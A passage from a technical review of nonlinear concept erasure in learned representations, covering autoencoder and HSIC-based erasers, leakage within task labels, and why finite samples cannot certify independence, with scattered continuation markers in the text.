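Akbari and colleagues found that probes can miss information that a representation still contains. After a single encoder with four hidden layers, the MLP probes predicted gender no better than the majority rate, while the SVM reached about 80%. Akbari and colleagues then applied the eigenvalue step to reduce the number of dimensions and trained new MLPs, which did about as well as the SVM. The first MLPs had failed because the information was hard to learn.

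They therefore also check whether a flexible network can memorise the gender labels of its own training data. By the end of erasure, an MLP with five hidden layers had close to chance accuracy even on this data, which they take as a sign that the two groups' vectors overlap.

Akbari and colleagues' fairness results suggest that some dependence remained. For BERT's biography vectors, the average difference between women and men in how often a classifier predicted a profession fell from 0.0204 to 0.0147 after erasure. Summed over 28 professions, the difference was 0.57 before erasure, which Saillenfest and Lemberger also report, and 0.41 after. With independent vectors, the total would be zero apart from sampling error. At 0.41, the predicted profession alone is enough to predict gender with a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Akbari and colleagues don't give the gender probe's accuracy beside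 this figure, so the vectors may come from a point before the end of the curve.

Akbari and colleagues do not prove how low training brings HSIC, and they describe a guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder computes X′ from X alone, so it is a label-free eraser. The decoder receives X′ and the true Z and tries to rebuild X. Training minimises

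E‖X − d(X′, Z)‖² + λ·HSIC(X′, Z),

where d is the decoder and λ sets how much independence counts. Since the decoder gets Z separately, the encoder doesn't need to put it in X′, and the HSIC penalty discourages it from doing so. Everything else about X has to pass through X′.

They replace Obliviator's way of preserving information because HSIC is a poor measure of how much information survives. Multiplying X′ by a tiny positive number is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information with X unchanged. But a Gaussian kernel of fixed width then gives nearly the same value for every pair of vectors, and HSIC falls towards zero. Reconstruction is closer to the real goal, because an X′ that is independent of Z reaches the previous section's ceiling on retained information, H(X | Z), exactly when a decoder can rebuild X perfectly from X′ and Z.

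#### The theorem

Simai and colleagues write X = f(U, Z), where U is all the content of the representation other than the attribute, and assume that:

- f is *injective*, meaning that different pairs (U, Z) always give different vectors;
- U is independent of Z;
- the variables take discrete values.

By the theorem, if the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and X′ is independent of Z, then I(X; X′) = H(X | Z) = H(U), and no other deterministic function of X that is independent of Z keeps more information about X. The first equality holds because X′ then reaches the upper bound, H(X | Z). The second holds because injectivity makes X and U correspond one to one once Z is known, and U has the same entropy in every category because it is independent of Z.

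Simai and colleagues call the result "perfect nonlinear guardedness". The protection against classifiers follows entirely from the assumption that X′ is independent of Z. The theorem adds that such an X′ loses no information except the attribute.

Injectivity implies that X determines Z, as the disjoint supports did for perfect erasure functions. This rules out the earlier example X = T + Z, where X = 1 can come from two different pairs of T and Z. Injectivity is plausible for the biographies, where probes recover gender from the unedited vectors more than 99% of the time, but doubtful for DIAL-Mention, where Akbari and colleagues' probes reach about 80% accuracy before any editing.

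U and Z are not independent whenever men and women tend to have different professions, as they do in the biographies. To test the effect of this dependence, Simai and colleagues simulated data in which U had three parts and Z had four categories, and made Z depend more and more on one part of U. An MLP probe predicting Z from X′ stayed at the chance level of 25% throughout. The two parts of U unrelated to Z remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the part tied to Z gradually became harder to recover.

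They also prove that if the mean squared reconstruction error is at most ε, and a change in X never changes the inferred U by more than L times as much, then someone with X′ and Z can recover U with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. This limits how much useful content is lost, but not how much of Z leaks when the HSIC penalty is small but not zero.

Simai and colleagues note that their guarantees apply to representations that meet the ideal conditions, which training on a finite sample may not achieve. Their penalty also ignores the length of X′, because they scale every X′ to length 1 before estimating HSIC so that the encoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking its output. In the running example, scaling X to length 1 would leave only its sign, which is independent of Z, so the penalty would be zero even for an unedited X. Probes would be needed to detect any information carried by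 the length.

#### Results

Simai and colleagues ran their method and Obliviator on the same biography vectors with the same probes, so these figures are comparable. Their attribute probe is an MLP with five hidden layers, and they use the best of three training runs. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7% accuracy.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
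| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

The ranges cover Obliviator with and without task labels. Before erasure, profession accuracy was 80.5% for BERT, 84.8% for DeepSeek and 83.4% for LLaMA, and the gender probe's accuracy was at least 99.4% for all three. With the recommended λ of 5, gender accuracy on BERT's vectors fell to 54.7% and profession accuracy to 72.3%.

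For each method, Simai and colleagues trained five versions from different random starting points and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. Even with this selection, the LLaMA result is 9 points above the majority rate.

L-EOPARD's 65.5% profession accuracy at 55.9% gender accuracy isn't directly comparable with the autoencoder's 74% at about 56%, because the two evaluations used different probes. Simai and colleagues also ran L-EOPARD under their own protocol and found that it and the other earlier methods either lost more profession accuracy or left more gender information than the autoencoder did.

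They then tested the erased BERT vectors with other kinds of probe. The table gives each probe's accuracy in predicting the attribute. A nearest-neighbour probe assigns each vector the most common label among the vectors closest to it.

| Probe | Biographies, gender | DIAL-Mention, race | DIAL-Sentiment, race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority rate | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| MLP with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
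| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

Task accuracy with the same three probes was 73% to 75% on the biographies, 69% to 71% on DIAL-Mention, and 62% to 67% on DIAL-Sentiment. On DIAL-Mention, nearest neighbours recovered 4 points more than the MLP, so an evaluation that used only the MLP would have understated the leak.

For the two sets of tweets, they also tested independence directly with a *permutation test*, which computes HSIC on held-out data, shuffles the labels many times, and checks whether the real value is unusually large compared with the values from shuffled labels. They ran the test on 20 separate subsamples at each size. At the 5% level they used, about one test in 20 would reject independence even if it held.

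| Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited BERT, both datasets | 20 of 20 reject | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, DIAL-Mention | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, DIAL-Sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The erased vectors therefore still depend on race, but only weakly. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-Mention and 67 on DIAL-Sentiment. On DIAL-Sentiment, no probe in the table above beat the majority rate by more than a point, yet half of the large tests rejected independence. Plain accuracy can miss dependence entirely when one category is more common, as in the earlier medical example.

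#### Undoing the edit

The decoder can also convert a vector from one category to another, given X′ with a different Z. Simai and colleagues used this to turn toxic states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B into non-toxic ones, and compared this method with MiMiC, an affine edit that matches the means and covariances of the two categories. They then trained new probes to tell which states had originally been toxic. A probe on the unedited states was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

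After MiMiC, the probes were right 71.3% of the time, less often than after any other method. But MiMiC is an invertible map, so an attacker who knows the published formula can undo it. When Simai and colleagues undid it, new probes were right 84.9% of the time. The autoencoder's conversion passes through a narrower vector of 512 numbers and has no inverse, and the probes' accuracy stayed at 77.1%. Neither method came close to hiding the original toxicity, although the prompt's topic alone predicts it 71.4% of the time.

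### Leakage among people with the same task label

All these figures are for an attacker who has only the edited vector. He et al. consider one who also knows the task label, such as a hospital that has both a patient's vector and the diagnosis. They used images instead of text, testing 85 pairs of facial attributes from CelebA with four vision models and 19,237 chest radiographs with three. For each eraser, they trained a logistic regression and an MLP as attackers and used whichever did better on validation data.

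In the radiographs, 88% of the patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore rank patients by their chance of having a tube with an AUROC of about 0.89. After LEACE, an attacker with only the vectors did worse than this, but tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis. The vectors still reveal more than the diagnosis, though an auditor who saw only the attacker's overall score might conclude otherwise. On CelebA, the attribute also remained detectable within task classes after LEACE in all four models. The gap between the usual audit and the audit within task classes grew as the task and the attribute became more strongly associated.

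He and colleagues tested only linear erasers in these experiments: LEACE, SPLINCE, a regression that subtracts what the attribute explains, and their own variant. For erasers that aim at full independence, they give a proof instead of a test. Suppose the task label W and the attribute Z each have two values and are associated. If X′ is independent of Z and still carries information about W, then anyone who knows W can learn something about Z from X′.

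The radiographs show why. Suppose a detector flags 90% of patients with a collapsed lung and 10% of the others, whether or not they have a tube. It then flags about 80% of the patients with tubes and 19% of those without. Independence requires these two rates to be equal, so the detector has to treat patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on the tube, and the attacker can use those differences.

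The same conflict can arise when W and Z are unrelated, as in the earlier example of two coin flips where X′ records only whether they match.

The proof applies to the biographies if, for example, W records whether someone is a nurse and nursing is more common among women. If an eraser makes the vectors fully independent of gender but keeps any information about who is a nurse, a reader who knows whether the person is a nurse will always be able to learn something about gender from the vectors.

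This may be one reason why Obliviator was so slow to lower gender accuracy by the last few points. At an intermediate stage, with gender accuracy at about 60% and profession accuracy at about 85% on fine-tuned BERT vectors, Akbari and colleagues plotted the professors and the physicians. Men and women were indistinguishable within each profession. Much of the remaining 60% may therefore have come from the professions, since predicting gender from only the professions that a classifier assigns to unedited BERT vectors gives a balanced accuracy of about 64%. To lower gender accuracy further, the eraser has to make the professions harder to tell apart or make men and women in the same profession look different.

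## Why a finite sample cannot certify independence

A probe that fails to predict Z from the edited vectors gives only a lower bound on how well an adversary can predict Z, since a larger network, or the same network trained again, may do better. To guarantee independence, a designer needs an upper bound that covers every classifier.

The two limits can be far apart. *Fair Normalizing Flows* attacked three encoders trained against an adversary on Adult, a dataset of census records. Against one of them, MaxEnt-ARL, networks of the kind used in its training reached 50.00% accuracy, no better than guessing, but an attack reached 85.18% after a simple preprocessing step. Against another, LAFTR, small networks reached 72.05% and larger ones reached 84.58%.

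In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) measured the *gap*, the difference between two groups in how often a classifier outputs "yes". The gap is never more than the total variation distance. Their data formed two three-dimensional spirals, one for each group. The gap was 0.05 for an auditor network trained alongside the encoder and 0.79 for a classifier trained afterwards.

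Better probes exposed these leaks. But for any probe or test chosen in advance, there is some dependence that it will miss.

### Ten billion hidden cells

Let X be uniform between 0 and 1. Divide the interval into ten billion equal cells, toss a fair coin once for each cell, and let Z be the result for the cell that contains X. X then determines Z, and their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary attribute.

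Ten thousand samples form about 50 million pairs, and each pair shares a cell with probability one in ten billion, so the chance that at least one pair does is about 0.5%. If no two samples share a cell, each label comes from a separate coin flip, and the labels follow exactly the distribution they would have if Z were independent of X.

Take any test that wrongly rejects independence 5% of the time. Averaged over the coin tosses, it rejects independence for the hidden-cell data at most 5.5% of the time. So for at least one pattern of cells, the test misses the dependence at least 94.5% of the time. With enough cells, this average rejection rate is as close to 5% as we like, at any sample size. No test therefore has power against every dependence. Someone who knew the pattern could build a test for it, but that test would miss almost all the other patterns.

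A classifier trained on the 10,000 samples does no better. The chance that a new point falls in a cell the classifier has seen is one in a million, so its average accuracy over the possible patterns is at most 50.00005%. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove a general version for K equally likely vectors, each with its own random bit. The true gap is 1, but for some assignment of the bits, an auditor with n samples finds a gap that is smaller by at least (1 − 1/K)ⁿ on average. In this example, that difference is 0.999999. The argument applies to any encoder that sends different inputs to different vectors, because some choice of input data will produce such a pattern.

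Detecting the pattern takes far less data than exploiting it. Among a million samples, about 50 pairs share a cell, and the labels in each pair agree, so a tester who knew the cell boundaries would reject independence with near certainty. A classifier trained on the same samples would learn the label for only one cell in ten thousand. An adversary with no more data than the auditor therefore gains almost nothing from this kind of leak, but one who has much more data, or who knows how the pattern arose, could exploit it.

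A representation can contain a pattern that no realistic sample would reveal, even if each cell covers a wide range of values in every coordinate. Dividing the space by the signs of 34 coordinates gives 17 billion cells, and BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates.

### Bounds on mutual information

The same example rules out a useful upper bound on mutual information. Suppose a procedure returns an upper bound that holds with probability 95% for every distribution. On hidden-cell data, it must return about 1 bit or more at least 95% of the time. Independent data looks the same except with probability 0.5%, so the procedure must also return about 1 bit or more on at least 94.5% of independent samples. Such a bound is uninformative, because a binary attribute always has at most 1 bit of mutual information with any variable.

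McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on lower bounds. Take any procedure whose output is at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%, for every distribution. Given N samples, with N at least 50, its output is at most

2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 96%, however large the true value is. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The theorem doesn't cover upper bounds.

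N samples are too few to distinguish a distribution with a vast number of rare values from one with only a constant times N² values, because samples from either may contain no repeats. The second distribution's entropy is at most the logarithm of its number of values. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a lower bound on mutual information that must hold for both distributions can't exceed that logarithm.

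For 10,000 samples, the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits. It therefore does not prevent us from proving that an eraser leaks a binary attribute, but it does restrict claims about how much information an eraser keeps. Certifying that X′ retains 200 bits about X, without assumptions about the distribution, would take about 10²⁹ samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that MINE, a neural-network estimator of mutual information, needs only a polynomial number of samples. They propose instead estimating mutual information as the difference of two estimated entropies, which can produce large values but guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

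### What a test of independence can do

The permutation test that Simai and colleagues used controls false alarms. If X′ and Z are independent, the true pairing of vectors and labels is no different from a random shuffle, so the measured HSIC ranks in the top 5% of the shuffled values at most 5% of the time, for any distribution and any sample size. A rejection is therefore good evidence of dependence, but a pass is weak evidence of independence unless the test was likely to detect the kind of dependence the designer cares about.

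With characteristic kernels, HSIC is positive for every dependence, and its estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. The test therefore detects any fixed dependence, including any one pattern of hidden cells, once the sample is large enough. The required size depends on how smooth the dependence is.

For example, let X be standard normal, and let Z be 1 with probability (1 + sin ωx)/2 when X = x. A larger ω makes the probability oscillate faster. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − c)²/2) on X and the label-matching kernel on Z,

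HSIC = (e^{−ω²/3} − e^{−ω²}) / (4√3).

Under independence, the HSIC estimate from a sample of size n is typically about 0.2/n, so the test can detect dependence only when the true HSIC is clearly larger than this.

| ω | Length of one wave | HSIC | Rough sample needed | Best classifier's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.007 | 100 | 82% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 500,000 | 82% |
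| 10 | 0.63 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 82% |

The leak is equally serious in all three rows. A kernel one tenth as wide would detect the fastest oscillation with about a hundred samples, but the tester would have to know to try it. In hundreds of dimensions, a narrow kernel also gives almost every pair of vectors a similarity near zero.

Akbari and colleagues' restriction to smooth functions therefore relies on the dependence being smooth. Sample size also matters. In Simai and colleagues' tests on DIAL-Mention, 1,000 tweets were too few to detect a dependence that often appeared with 5,000.

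More training data doesn't guarantee independence either. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trains representations with a penalty on distance covariance, another measure of dependence that is zero only when the variables are independent. Under the paper's assumptions, the learned representation's distance covariance exceeds that of the ideal solution to the same training problem by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. But the ideal solution balances independence against task accuracy, so its distance covariance may not be zero.

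### Why covariances are easier

Linear guardedness depends on finitely many averages. Suppose the edited vectors have 768 coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and the designer has 5,000 new vectors from each of two categories. Hoeffding's inequality then lets the designer estimate all 768 differences between the category means to within 0.07, with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. The coordinates must be bounded because a huge value too rare to appear in the sample could otherwise shift a mean.

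A sample still can't show that the covariance is exactly zero in the population, and LEACE makes it exactly zero only in the data used to fit it. As He and colleagues note, even testing a probe on held-out data doesn't establish linear guardedness, because the test measures only what that one probe can predict.

In high dimensions, the difference between sample and population can be large. Suppose two categories are normal with the same covariance matrix and widely separated means, and the designer fits LEACE on 5,000 vectors from each. In whitened coordinates, the error in the estimated difference between the means has a length of about

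√(768 × 2/5,000) = 0.55 standard deviations.

LEACE deletes the estimated direction, which leaves a true difference of about this length in another direction. A linear classifier using that direction would be right about 61% of the time on new data. Nobody could find the direction from the edited fitting data, where the means are equal, but an adversary with enough new vectors could. With 200,000 vectors from each category in the fitting data, the classifier's accuracy falls to about 52%.

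Collecting more data therefore moves us toward linear guardedness at a predictable rate. Certifying guardedness against every classifier requires an extra assumption that rules out hidden cells.

### Encoders with finitely many outputs

One solution is to restrict the encoder to a small number of outputs. The encoder in *FARE* is a decision tree with k leaves, and all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same vector. The leaves are then the only cells an adversary can use, and the designer can count the members of each group in every one. The certificate takes three steps:

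- The designer uses the training data to bound each group's share of the population.
- On validation data that played no part in building the tree, the designer sets an upper confidence limit on each group's share in every leaf. The limits are loose enough to hold for all k leaves at once.
- On test data, the designer averages the resulting limits on the adversary's success in each leaf, weighted by how often the leaf occurs, and adds an allowance for sampling error.

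The result is an upper limit S on the best adversary's balanced accuracy, and no classifier's gap can exceed 2S − 1. In the paper's experiments, the certificate holds with 95% confidence for every classifier. It holds for any shape of distribution, but the samples must be independent and later data must come from the same distribution.

In an experiment on health records, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on the vectors predicted the task label with 79.3% accuracy and had a gap of 26.2%. The certified limit on the gap was 39.1%, so no adversary could guess the age group with a balanced accuracy above about 70%. Another 24 classifiers trained on the same vectors, half of them trained to be as unfair as possible, all had gaps below the limit.

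The certificate gets looser as the number of leaves grows, because each leaf contains fewer samples. Suppose there are two equally common groups, the vectors are independent of group, and the designer has 10,000 validation items spread evenly over the leaves. Uncertainty about the shares alone puts the certified limit at about 0.09 with 10 leaves and 0.35 with 100. With ten billion leaves, almost all would be empty and the certificate would be useless.

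Using few leaves also discards most of the representation, since a vector with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, or 6.6 bits for 100 leaves. This severely restricts anyone who wants to edit a language model's vectors and use them for many tasks. Even on tabular data, when *FARE* reused its health representations for five new tasks and kept the measured gap to 0.20 or less, the certified limits ranged from 0.48 to 0.73.

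### Known densities

A designer who knows the density of X in each group can calculate the best adversary if the encoders are invertible, as in *Fair Normalizing Flows*. That method uses a separate encoder for each group, so it needs the group label of every item. The designer then only has to estimate how often the best adversary answers "1" in each group. By the paper's bound, about 87,000 samples from each group are enough for 95% confidence that the true total variation distance is at most 0.01 above the estimate.

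On Adult, the calculated limit on any adversary's accuracy was 61.12%, and the strongest attack reached 59.56%. But that limit is only as reliable as the estimates of the original densities used to calculate it. The paper proves that if each estimated density is within total variation distance ε/2 of the true one, the calculated limit on the gap is at most ε too low. The paper also says that ε is often intractable to compute.

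In the hidden-cell example, an estimate that treats both groups as uniform fits a sample of 10,000 well, but it is at distance ½ from each group's true distribution. So ε is 1, and the corrected limit allows any gap. The paper suggests that a regulator might supply trusted densities. That would shift responsibility for the assumption to the regulator, who would face the same statistical problem.

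### Added noise

Gitiaux and Rangwala add normal noise to every coordinate of the encoder's output, which blurs neighbouring cells together. Let R be the greatest length of the encoder's output and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With n₀ and n₁ samples from the two groups, the average error in the estimated largest gap is at most

2 exp(R²/2σ²) (n₀^{−1/2} + n₁^{−1/2}).

The bound holds for every data distribution and doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, but it is only useful with a lot of noise. With 5,000 samples from each group, the bound is 0.09 if σ equals R. If σ is a third of R, it is 5.1, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.09 would take about 3,000 times as much data.

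The bound also limits only the average error over all possible samples. *FARE* objects that this guarantees nothing about the particular sample a designer has collected.

On the two spirals, adding noise brought the estimated gap much closer to the gap a new classifier could achieve. The estimate was 0.08 and the classifier reached 0.13, compared with 0.05 and 0.79 for the adversarial method. But the classifier still exceeded the estimate, and the error in rebuilding the original data rose from 0.09 to 1.19.

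### Restricting the adversary

A finite sample can also certify protection against a simple enough family of classifiers. Suppose X′ is a single number and the designer has 5,000 values from each group. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality lets the designer estimate the gap of every threshold rule at once to within 0.042, with 95% confidence. On the hidden-cell data, such a certificate would correctly show that no threshold has a large gap, even though X determines Z. *FARE* rejects certificates for a single family of classifiers because whoever releases the vectors can't control which models other people train on them.

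*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, a method that lets the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. FRG trains an encoder on one part of the data and then trains an adversary to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's output. On held-out data, FRG calculates an upper confidence limit for that adversary's gap. If the limit is below the user's threshold, FRG returns the encoder, and otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test a second encoder on the same held-out data, because with enough attempts an unfair encoder would pass by luck.

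Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets, with 20 training runs per setting, allowing a 10% failure rate. The measured gap stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of runs, and FRG returned an encoder in at least 90%. *FARE* also kept the gap low, but its certified limits were often several times larger than the user's threshold.

FRG's tighter limits depend on a much stronger assumption, that the adversary is the best possible one. In practice, the adversary is a trained network. On the hidden-cell data, a network trained on 10,000 samples would have an average gap of about one in a million, so FRG would probably accept a representation that determines Z. The confidence level accounts for sampling error in measuring one adversary's gap, but not for the possibility of a better adversary. The experiments can't rule out a better adversary either, because they also measure the gap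 with trained classifiers.
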